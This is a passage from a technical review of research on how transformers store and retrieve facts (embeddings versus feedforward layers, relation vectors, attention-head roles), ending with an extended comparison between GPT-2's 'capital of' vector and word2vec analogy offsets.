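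The trained embeddings had the predicted structure. For each relation, a linear map could read the answers from the subject embeddings almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the map. The same procedure failed on the frozen embeddings. When the researchers changed a subject's embedding so that the map for one relation read out a different answer, the model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its answers for the other relations.

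They then tested whether the feedforward layer had stored any facts. They froze the whole trained network except the subject embeddings and drew a new set of random facts. Without further training, they calculated each subject's new embedding as the shortest vector from which the existing linear maps would read its new answers. If the layer had been a table of the old facts, the model should have done no better than guessing on the new ones.

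Instead, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. The paper calls the accuracy "substantial" rather than perfect, so the layer may have held some information specific to the old facts, or the calculated embeddings may have been imprecise. In models trained with frozen random embeddings, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance. The accuracy on new facts is the most direct evidence that a feedforward layer can learn a general way to fetch facts without storing them.

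The two kinds of storage also lead to different mistakes. With only 48 entries per embedding, the model was right 59% of the time, and 84% of its errors were correct answers about the same subject but for another relation, such as Poland's currency instead of its capital. By chance, this would happen in 0.4% of errors. In a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%. Counting such errors could help identify the kind of storage in a pretrained model. Merullo and colleagues saw a different error, Vienna for Armenia, which has the right relation but the wrong subject. However, their intervention had supplied the relation from outside.

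### Adding a relation to a subject

In the designs so far, the feedforward layer outputs the answer itself, which differs from subject to subject. An appendix to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives a simpler design for the case where every answer belongs to only one subject and one relation:

subject = (v, 0), relation = (0, u), answer = (v, u)

Here v is a code for the subject and u a code for the relation. The answer is exactly the sum of the other two vectors, so the network only has to add them and needs no feedforward layer. The embeddings store the link between Poland and Warsaw, since both contain the same v.

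Bu and colleagues assume a similar structure. In their mathematical model, each task has a vector a, such as "capital of", and a second vector b that separates the two subjects in the task. For example, +b could stand for Japan and Tokyo, and −b for France and Paris. Ignoring noise,

question word = 0.1a ± b, answer = a ± b

The model has one attention head, which reads the tokens before the question word. The model normalises the head's output and adds it to the question word's vector. The head's value matrix acts as the feedforward layer. Adding a to the question word's vector gives 1.1a ± b, which is closer to the right answer than to any other word.

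Bu and colleagues proved that what the head learns depends on the training data. If the model trains on questions and answers, such as "What is the capital of Japan?" followed by "Tokyo", the tokens before "Japan" contain a but not b, so the head learns to output a alone. Its error can then become arbitrarily small, even on lists of pairs such as "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", a format absent from the training data.

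If the model trains on such lists instead, the earlier words also contain b. The head learns accidental connections between these words and the answers, and its output mixes a with b. In a simulation of this case, the test error stayed at about 0.2.

They also proved a version of the transplant result. After training on questions and answers, the vector the head produces in one prompt gives the right answer when added to another question word from the same task. This also holds for words absent from training, provided the new question word and its answer share the same new b.

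Because of that condition, the theory explains how a model can learn to supply "capital of" only if Poland and Warsaw already have something in common. It also covers only tasks with two possible answers and models with one attention layer.

The three designs give different results when an experimenter moves the added vector from a prompt about Poland to one about China:

| Design | Where the facts are | Vector added for Poland | Answer it favours for China |
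|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer as a table | Feedforward weights | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Feedforward layer as a selector | Subject embeddings | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Subject plus relation | Embeddings of subjects and answers | "Capital of" | Beijing |

Failing the transplant test therefore doesn't show that a layer stores facts, because a selector, which applies the same rule to every subject, fails it just as a table does. Removing a selector would damage every fact, as expected of a shared rule, so the transplant and removal tests can give conflicting results for the same layer.

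The o vector behaves like the added relation in the last row, though earlier layers could still use a table or a selector.

### Working out the relation from examples

A prompt with worked examples may not name the relation. After "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," the model has to infer that the answer should be a country. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on 256 synthetic subjects with eight kinds of attribute. In the training text, each attribute followed filler tokens whose statistics indicated its kind. The model first learned which kind of attribute to give and then the exact one, an order similar to the one Nichani and colleagues found. But its accuracy was near zero on lists of pairs without the filler.

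Further training on such lists fixed this. It used only half of the subjects, but the model then answered correctly about the other half too. The model had already learned the facts about them, so it only needed a new way to determine which fact the prompt asked for.

To explain this result, Vasudeva and colleagues designed a one-layer transformer without a feedforward layer. One head, the relation head, adds 1 to the score of every attribute of the requested kind. Another, the subject head, subtracts 1 from every attribute that doesn't belong to the subject. When the request is for Poland's capital, "Warsaw" ends with a score of 1. "Beijing" is a capital but not Poland's, and "złoty" is Poland's currency, not its capital, so both end with 0. "Yen" is neither a capital nor Polish, so it ends with −1.

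The relation head's output is the same for every subject, like a constant relation vector, and the subject head stores the individual facts. In a trained model with three heads, two took on these roles, and their outputs closely matched the design. To handle lists of pairs, the relation head has to learn to recognise the relation from the example answers, but the facts stored in the subject head can stay the same. A single attention layer can therefore contain both a shared rule and a lookup.

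In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) obtained similar flexibility from a complete table of facts. They built a feedforward layer that takes any two of subject, relation and answer and returns the third, and they trained only the attention weights. Given two examples and a new subject, the model writes down the relation, then uses it to find the answer. Without writing down the relation, it could not get more than a third of the answers right.

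Their illustration uses two relations that are easy to confuse, "born in" and "worked in". Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. If the prompt pairs Jack with Boston and Alice with New York, the relation is "born in". But if attention adds all four names together with equal weight, the sum doesn't show who goes with which city.

The trained model solved this by giving both members of a pair the same weight and varying that weight between pairs. The layer squares its inputs, so each relation's score is the sum of the squared combined weights of its matching pairs. Suppose Jack and Boston each get a weight of 0.3, and Alice and New York each get 0.1. "Born in" then scores 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40, and "worked in" scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If all four had a weight of 0.2, both relations would score 0.32.

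In experiments, eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, and similar attention patterns appeared when the feedforward layer was trained instead of built by hand. The model could then answer about subjects missing from those eight sequences, even though its facts came from a table with separate entries. Success with new subjects after a little extra training is therefore not evidence against lookup.

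### Replacing the training data

In the experiment with new embeddings, the feedforward layer was reusable and the embeddings held the facts. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found the reverse. They trained transformers to memorise 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits, some appearing much more often than others. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the sequences with new ones.

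Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, so the models had learned something that helped with any sequence. By the end, a one-layer model had forgotten the original sequences. The researchers then restored this model's feedforward weights from just before the switch and kept its new attention weights. The hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance without further training, so the old feedforward weights held much of what the model had forgotten.

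The attention weights provided the reusable part, with many heads reading from fixed positions regardless of the digits there. A linear classifier could identify new sequences from the attention output with over 80% accuracy early in training, but it stayed well below 50% on the feedforward output. The heads seem to produce a description of the sequence, which the feedforward layer uses to look up the next digit.

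The two experiments differ in what the embeddings can hold. The binary task has only two tokens, so their embeddings can't store facts about a particular sequence, and those facts have to be stored in other weights. When every subject has its own token, the subject's embedding can hold its answers. Real names fall in between. The embedding of a one-token country name could hold facts about the country, but most people's names are split into pieces that other names share, so facts about them would need later layers.

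### Tests on pretrained models

Only some of these findings have counterparts in large models. The evidence for embedding storage comes from *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, which fitted linear maps to five pretrained models with 0.5 billion to about 14 billion parameters. For facts about people, maps applied to the embeddings reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.44, compared with 0.69 at the best layer. The embeddings therefore hold part of the information and the layers add more, which is consistent with subject enrichment.

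The researchers had used an AI model, Claude, to compile those facts, so they repeated the test on a dataset drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only facts that the model being tested could recall. In three models, the right answer ranked first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The maps were right about 85% of the time for the languages a person speaks, but only 30% and 35% of the time for birthplaces in the two Llama models. Birthplaces, like capitals, have many possible answers.

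They also trained a one-layer model from scratch on about 184,000 sentences stating the same kinds of facts. It learned nearly all of them, and linear maps recovered 71% of the answers from the embeddings. In a similar experiment in which every name was a single token, the maps recovered over 97%. This supports the idea that splitting names into several tokens makes it harder to store facts in embeddings.

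These tests show that the answers are readable, but the researchers acknowledge not having shown that pretrained models use them in this way. A stronger test would add several invented facts to a subject's vector at once and check whether the later layers produce the right one for each question. The ROME editing method comes close, but it searches for a new vector for each edit, so it doesn't show that the later layers apply a general selection rule.

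The division between subject heads and relation heads has better support. Chughtai and colleagues found both kinds of head in Pythia-2.8B, although the feedforward layers in that model also do some of what the relation heads do.

The findings about training still need tests on large models. Researchers could use saved checkpoints from Pythia's training to see whether the model learns to answer with some capital before it learns the right one. They could also fine-tune copies of one model on questions and answers or on lists of pairs, and compare the resulting relation vectors. Exchanging feedforward weights between checkpoints would be harder to interpret in a deep model than in a one-layer model, where the feedforward layer only has to work with one set of attention weights. In a deep model, every layer depends on changes in all the layers before it, so an exchange could fail simply because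 the new weights don't match the rest of the model.

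## Whether this is the word2vec analogy offset

Merullo and colleagues liken the "capital of" vector in GPT2-Medium to the word2vec offset that leads from France to Paris. The comparison contains four claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

- Same form: one constant difference turns many subjects into their answers.
- Same vectors: the feedforward output is the difference between the model's own vectors for a capital and its country.
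- Same failures: the relations that defeat word2vec's arithmetic also have no constant vector in a transformer.
- Same origin: both patterns come from the statistics of which words occur together.

Vector arithmetic works less well in word2vec than the famous examples suggest, and this affects how much any comparison with the word2vec analogy offset would mean.

### The analogy test

Word2vec learns by prediction. Its skip-gram version goes through a text and adjusts each word's vector so that it better predicts the words shortly before and after it. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, then tested whether the vectors capture relations between words. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they compute

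X = biggest − big + small

and take the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with X. They leave the three words in the question out of the search.

The word2vec analogy test set has 19,544 questions covering 14 relations. Five relations concern meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and nine concern grammar, such as plurals. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected word. Skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. An older neural language model trained on the same text scored 23% and 53%.

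The idea behind the test is older than word2vec. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that people store concepts as points in a space. In their account, the four words of a good analogy form the corners of a parallelogram.

### Why the test leaves out the input words

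Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the analogy test with the input words allowed as answers. In 93% of cases, the word closest to the computed vector was the third word of the question. For "big is to biggest as small is to what?", the arithmetic usually gives "small".

A little algebra shows why. Let a and a* be the known pair, such as France and Paris, and let b and b* be the pair to complete, Poland and Warsaw. The test adds the offset a* − a to b. "Warsaw" beats "Poland" if

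(b + a* − a) · b* > (b + a* − a) · b

Suppose that all the vectors have length 1 and that Paris is as similar to France as Warsaw is to Poland. The condition then reduces to

cosine similarity of (a* − a) and (b* − b) > 0.5

The two offsets therefore have to point within 60 degrees of each other, but in real word vectors they often don't. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) summarises earlier measurements in which offsets for the same relation were closer to perpendicular than to parallel. They were still more parallel than the offsets of randomly matched words, so the regularity is real but weak.

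Disagreement in direction between the offsets is enough to produce Linzen's result. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) instead attributes the result to the offset usually being too short to move the sum away from b. But the length of the offsets cancels out in the algebra above, because a short offset also means that the right answer lies close to b.

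Excluding the input words can leave the right answer as the nearest remaining word even without the offset. When Linzen simply returned the nearest neighbour of b, the answer was right 70% of the time for plurals, because the nearest word to "banana", for example, is "bananas". Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave the right plural 45% of the time.

The offset still improves accuracy. In a word2vec space trained with a window of five words on either side, the standard method got 60% of the questions right, and simply choosing the nearest neighbour of b got 24% right. With a window of two words, the figures were 53% and 11%. The smaller window therefore gives better evidence for consistent offsets, because the gap between the two methods is larger, although the standard method's score is lower.

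Rogers and colleagues found that the method works best when the answer is already close to the input. On questions it got right, the two were often among each other's nearest neighbours. On many of the questions it got wrong, more than 90 other words lay between them.

### Same form

In word2vec, the difference between related words is only approximately constant, and solving analogies with it depends on a scoring rule that excludes the input words. Merullo and colleagues scored their transplants more strictly, so an input word such as "China" could still be the top answer. With their vector, the right capital ranked first for 21.3% of countries, a good result by this standard.

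However, they added the vector six times. In the algebra above, adding k copies of the offset changes the condition to

k × cosine similarity > 0.5

With six copies of the vector, a similarity of 0.09 would be enough for another word to outrank the input word. A transformer ranks words by logits, not cosine similarity, so this exact threshold doesn't apply to it. But six copies can still displace "China" even if the vector only roughly matches the direction from China to Beijing.

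If a relation is a constant difference and Paris minus France leads from countries to capitals, then France minus Paris should lead from capitals to countries. Linzen tested this by reversing the questions, and accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For well-known capitals, it was 90% when the question gave the capital and asked for the country, but 53% when it gave the country and asked for the capital, which is the direction in which the o vector works. The offset has the same length and lies along the same line both ways, so the difference has to come from the words that surround the answer in the embedding space.

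The only evidence on reversing the o vector comes from letter case, where subtracting it turned capitalised words into lowercase ones. A model that answers questions about capitals doesn't need to run the relation backwards, because asking which country Warsaw belongs to is a different prompt and could produce a different vector. One-way use is therefore a difference in how the network uses the vector, and doesn't show whether the vector can be reversed.

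Newer models also contain sums of this kind, though not always with a constant difference. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* fits the equation

answer = α × question word + β × separator + γ

separately along each of 30 directions in models of up to 32 billion parameters. A word2vec-style offset requires α to be 1. The fit leaves α free, and this makes a large difference. With α at −1 along an axis that runs from hot to cold, the equation can swap opposites, which no constant offset can do. The fit was in fact about as good for opposites (R² of 0.86 to 0.97 for the best directions) as for capitals (0.89 to 0.99). A good fit is therefore evidence of a linear rule, of which a constant offset is only one case.

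The same study tested whether the models use these directions by strengthening the part of the final separator's vector that lay along the three best-fitting ones, in five middle layers. This changed the answers of GPT-J, Pythia-12B and GPT-NeoX-20B in 96% to 100% of trials, compared with 1% to 25% for the three worst-fitting directions. In Gemma 3 27B, the newest model tested, it changed 70% and 72% of answers on two tasks but only 9% on the task of matching products to companies. The directions clearly affect the answers of the three older models, but a changed answer does not show that the model was computing this particular sum.

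A model's answers can also fit the parallelogram without the model computing any such sum. Liu and colleagues gave 846 analogies to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared their answers with people's. The models' answers fitted parallelograms better, and human raters preferred those of five of the six models, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage came from a long tail of poor human answers and disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers.

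But that comparison looked for parallelograms in GloVe, a separate set of word vectors similar to word2vec's. It found that good analogies tend to form parallelograms there, whoever writes them. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work had not established whether the models' own states have this structure.

### Same vectors

To compare the o vector with an analogy offset, you have to decide which vectors to subtract. Word2vec has one vector per word, but a transformer has an embedding row, an unembedding row, and a hidden vector that changes with the layer and the sentence.

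The unembedding rows are the closest counterpart to word2vec's vectors, because each word has one fixed row. If the o vector were the row for "Paris" minus the row for "France", it should have a positive cosine similarity with the "Paris" row and a negative one with the "France" row. If the two rows have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other, these values are 0.5 and −0.5. If the rows have a similarity of 0.9, the values are still 0.22 and −0.22.

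Lv and colleagues found that the feedforward output that makes the switch in GPT-2 small is barely aligned with either row, so the output as a whole is not the difference between them. It may contain that difference as a small part, since the constant component they fitted pointed from country to capital when they ignored all other directions. Most of the vector does something else, or at least something that comparing it with these two rows doesn't reveal.

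The other option is to subtract internal vectors, as Feucht and colleagues did with Llama 2 7B. They ran the model on short texts such as "She travelled to Athens" and "She travelled to Greece" and saved the vector at the last token. They tested whether Athens − Greece + China is closest to Beijing. With the raw vectors, this worked 47% of the time.

They suspected that the sum, which should concern only meaning, was noisy because a word's vector also records its spelling, first letter, language and so on. To filter out this noise, they used two kinds of attention head from their earlier work. Token induction heads copy exact tokens from earlier in a text, and concept induction heads copy a word's meaning. Concept induction heads must be able to separate meaning from everything else, so their weights can serve as a filter.

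Feucht and colleagues multiplied each head's output matrix O by its value matrix V and added up the products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

and multiplied every internal vector by L before doing the arithmetic. The score for capitals rose to 80%, about as good as the model's own accuracy when it sees five worked examples. Using all the model's heads in place of the concept heads worked less well on most tasks, so the gain doesn't come from attention weights in general.

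The token heads gave a different filter, suited to spelling, which raised accuracy on analogies such as code to coding from about 30% to about 80%. Analogies for plural nouns worked with either filter, but those for plural verbs ("searches") worked only with the token filter, perhaps because a verb's plural ending carries little meaning.

When Feucht and colleagues removed the opening words and gave the model each word alone, it did much worse on currencies. They suggest that the model can't recognise "real" as money without a phrase like "You will have to pay in" before it. Word2vec has no such context and uses one vector for every sense of "real".

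The scoring was lenient in that only words in the task could count as answers. For capitals, the sum had to give the right answer from a list of countries and capitals, not from the whole vocabulary. It was strict in that the input words remained possible answers, and for some grammatical relations the wrong answer was often one of them, as in Linzen's test.

Feucht and colleagues speculate on their project page that late feedforward layers have learned to work in the same filtered space. Their argument rests on order, because concept heads copy a word's meaning to the last position before the late feedforward layers run. Suppose the heads attend to "Poland", whose internal vector is x(Poland). They then add roughly L x(Poland) to the stream at the last position. To get what the heads would have added for Warsaw, a feedforward layer has to supply

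L x(Warsaw) − L x(Poland)

In the experiment with capitals, this difference was similar enough across countries that the one from Greece worked for China. The feedforward layer could therefore output the same vector across countries, and that vector would equal the filtered offset.

That makes the conjecture coherent, but the filter comes from Llama 2 7B and the o vector from GPT2-Medium. Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, and these two have different numbers of entries.

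Bu and colleagues' plots of GPT2-Medium's states come closest to a direct comparison. If a country's vector plus o lands near its capital's vector, then o is near the difference between the two vectors, but only in the two or three dimensions the plots show.

| | Word2vec offset | Filtered offset in Llama 2 7B | o vector in GPT2-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Two fixed word vectors, subtracted | Two internal vectors from separate texts, subtracted and filtered | One feedforward output, recorded as the model answers |
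| Where the addition happens | Outside any network | Outside the network, on saved vectors | Inside the network, in its last layers |
| Words that can win | Whole vocabulary without the input words | The task's own words, including the inputs | Whole vocabulary, including the country |
| Right capital in first place | 53% (well-known capitals, Linzen) | 80% | 21.3% (all countries and territories) |

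The percentages can't be ranked because the rules and the lists of countries differ. The first row shows the largest difference between the three. An experimenter computes the two offsets by subtraction, which leaves open whether any model ever uses such a vector. The network computes the o vector itself while answering a question about capitals. Even if the vectors were identical, word2vec couldn't show this.

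To test the conjecture directly, researchers could record Llama 2 7B's late feedforward outputs on a prompt about Poland and measure how much of each output lies in the filtered space. Feucht and colleagues found that L works just as well when reduced to its 256 strongest directions out of 4,096. A random vector would have about a sixteenth of its squared length in a space of that size, so a much larger share would support the conjecture. Researchers could then replace the recorded output with the filtered offset, Athens minus Greece, and check whether "Warsaw" is still the model's top prediction.

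### Same failures

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations, and they see a parallel with word vectors. They cite *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) for the finding that vector arithmetic fails on relations that are not one-to-one, such as country to language.

Gladkova and colleagues built a harder test than the 2013 one, with 40 relations and 50 word pairs each. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the old test scored 28.5% on the new one. The table shows some of their results beside the readings from GPT2-Medium. The accuracies in the table come from vectors they built directly from word counts, with a three-word window.

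| Relation | Word vectors, accuracy | Subject surfaces first in GPT2-Medium? |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 77% | Yes |
| Noun to plural | 71% | Mostly not |
| Verb to third person | 37% | Yes |
| Verb to past tense | 32% | Yes |
| Country to language | 28% | No |
| Adjective to "un-" form | 13% | Yes |
| Animal to kind | 10% | No |
| Person to nationality | 10% | No |

Capitals do well in both columns, and nationalities and kinds of animal do badly in both, but the other relations don't match. Plurals are nearly the best relation for word vectors but mostly lack the pattern in GPT2-Medium, while the "un-" forms are among the worst for word vectors and show the pattern clearly in GPT2-Medium. Across only eight relations, the columns agree little better than one might expect by chance.

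The number of answers also doesn't determine whether an offset works in word vectors. Forming "lifeless" from "life" is one-to-one, yet the same vectors got 0% of such questions right. In Linzen's test, the offset method got 69% of questions right for the many-to-one relation from US cities to their states, but only 17% in the other direction. So an offset can work quite well when many subjects share an answer, which the arithmetic of scores also allows.

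Some of the failures come from the test itself. Rogers and colleagues point out that excluding the input words can rule out the right answer. If the known pair is snow and white, and the question is the colour of sugar, the test excludes "white" even though it is correct. The same problem affects languages, because many countries share one. The readings from GPT2-Medium don't exclude the input words, so the missing pattern for languages there needs a different explanation.

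Uppercasing was the o vector's most reliable task, and Gladkova and colleagues could not have included it, because their vocabulary ignored capital letters.

Opposites are a better candidate for a shared failure, since adding the same vector can't turn each word of a pair into the other. Feucht and colleagues give this reason for expecting little from pairs such as "likely" and "unlikely". But the 2013 test always lists the plain word first, so a constant "un-" offset could still work because it only has to work in one direction. The low score that word vectors get on these pairs must have another cause, such as "unlikely" appearing in different contexts from "likely".

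Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared word vectors with human ratings of how similar two relations are, and found that the parallelogram captures some relations better than others. They argue that part of the mismatch comes from the geometry of vector spaces. Limits of that sort, like the one on opposites, would apply to any model that adds a constant vector. Shared limits would show that two systems do the same arithmetic, but not that they learned the same thing.

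### Same origin

Theories of why word2vec has offsets at all start from word counts. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often a word w and a nearby word c occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

Each word in word2vec has one vector as a word and another as a neighbour of other words. Training brings the dot product of w's first vector and c's second close to their PMI. Subtracting the values for France from those for Paris gives

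PMI(Paris, c) − PMI(France, c) = log [ p(c | Paris) / p(c | France) ]

The offset from France to Paris encodes a list of ratios, one for each neighbouring word. Suppose "mayor" is five times as common near "Paris" as near "France", and also five times as common near "Warsaw" as near "Poland". If the ratios match for every neighbouring word, the offset from France to Paris equals the offset from Poland to Warsaw.

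It is still unclear why the ratios should match. Allen and Hospedales proposed in 2019 that king − man + woman gives queen because the pair {king, woman} paraphrases the pair {man, queen}. By this they mean that the words surrounding "king" and "woman" when they occur together have the same distribution as the words surrounding "man" and "queen" when they occur together. They split the analogy's error into one term for how far the paraphrase fails and others for how much the words in each pair depend on each other.

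Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs the explanation needs, such as "king" and "woman", occurred within five words of each other. Word2vec trained on the same text with the same window still solved analogies about as well as expected. For each pair that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all pairs of common words by how closely they paraphrased it. The pair the analogy requires ranked, on average, between about 700,000th and 52 millionth, depending on the relation.

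This is strong evidence against the paraphrase explanation, at least for a corpus of this size. A much larger corpus would contain more of the pairs, but word2vec worked without them. Another explanation from 2019, by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, links PMI to the length of word vectors. It requires the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane, and Fournier and Dunbar think this is unlikely when the offsets are so far from parallel.

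Researchers don't agree on how word counts produce the offsets, but they have good reason to think that counts are the source. Gladkova and colleagues made vectors from counts alone, without a neural network, and these were strong and weak on the same relations as GloVe.

Transformers also learn ratios of probabilities. If x is the final vector for a text, the model's log probability for the next word c is u_c · x minus a term that is the same for every word. For two texts with final vectors x₁ and x₂,

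u_c · (x₁ − x₂) = log [ p(c | text 1) / p(c | text 2) ] + constant

Up to the constant, this has the same form as the difference in word2vec, but it describes a different probability. In word2vec, adding the offset to the vector for "Poland" changes which words are likely to appear near it, from words found near "Poland" to words found near "Warsaw". In GPT2-Medium, the o vector changes the likely next word from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The statistics behind the two could differ even if the formula is the same.

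The formula might explain why uppercasing is the o vector's best task. Capitalised words are more common at the start of a sentence, and this is about equally true of "Brown" and "Silver". A model that learned such ratios would have a nearly constant difference between lowercase and capitalised words. The ratios would vary more for capital cities, since Paris makes up a much larger share of writing about France than Canberra does of writing about Australia.

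The o vector may also have a different origin from the word2vec offset. Word2vec learns which words occur near each other, regardless of their order or the form of the sentence. But in Bu and colleagues' theorem, a model learns a clean relation vector from questions and answers and not from lists of word pairs. If this holds in large models, two collections of text with the same word counts could produce different relation vectors, so word counts alone would not explain the o vector.

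Models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, would allow a test. For each relation, one could measure how constant the ratios are across subjects in the training text, then check whether the relations with the steadiest ratios are those whose feedforward outputs work in other prompts. The test would have to hold the model's accuracy fixed, because relations the model has seen more often are likely to have both steadier counts and better answers. A remaining link would connect the transformer's vector to word statistics. If there was none, the transformer would resemble word2vec mainly in its arithmetic.
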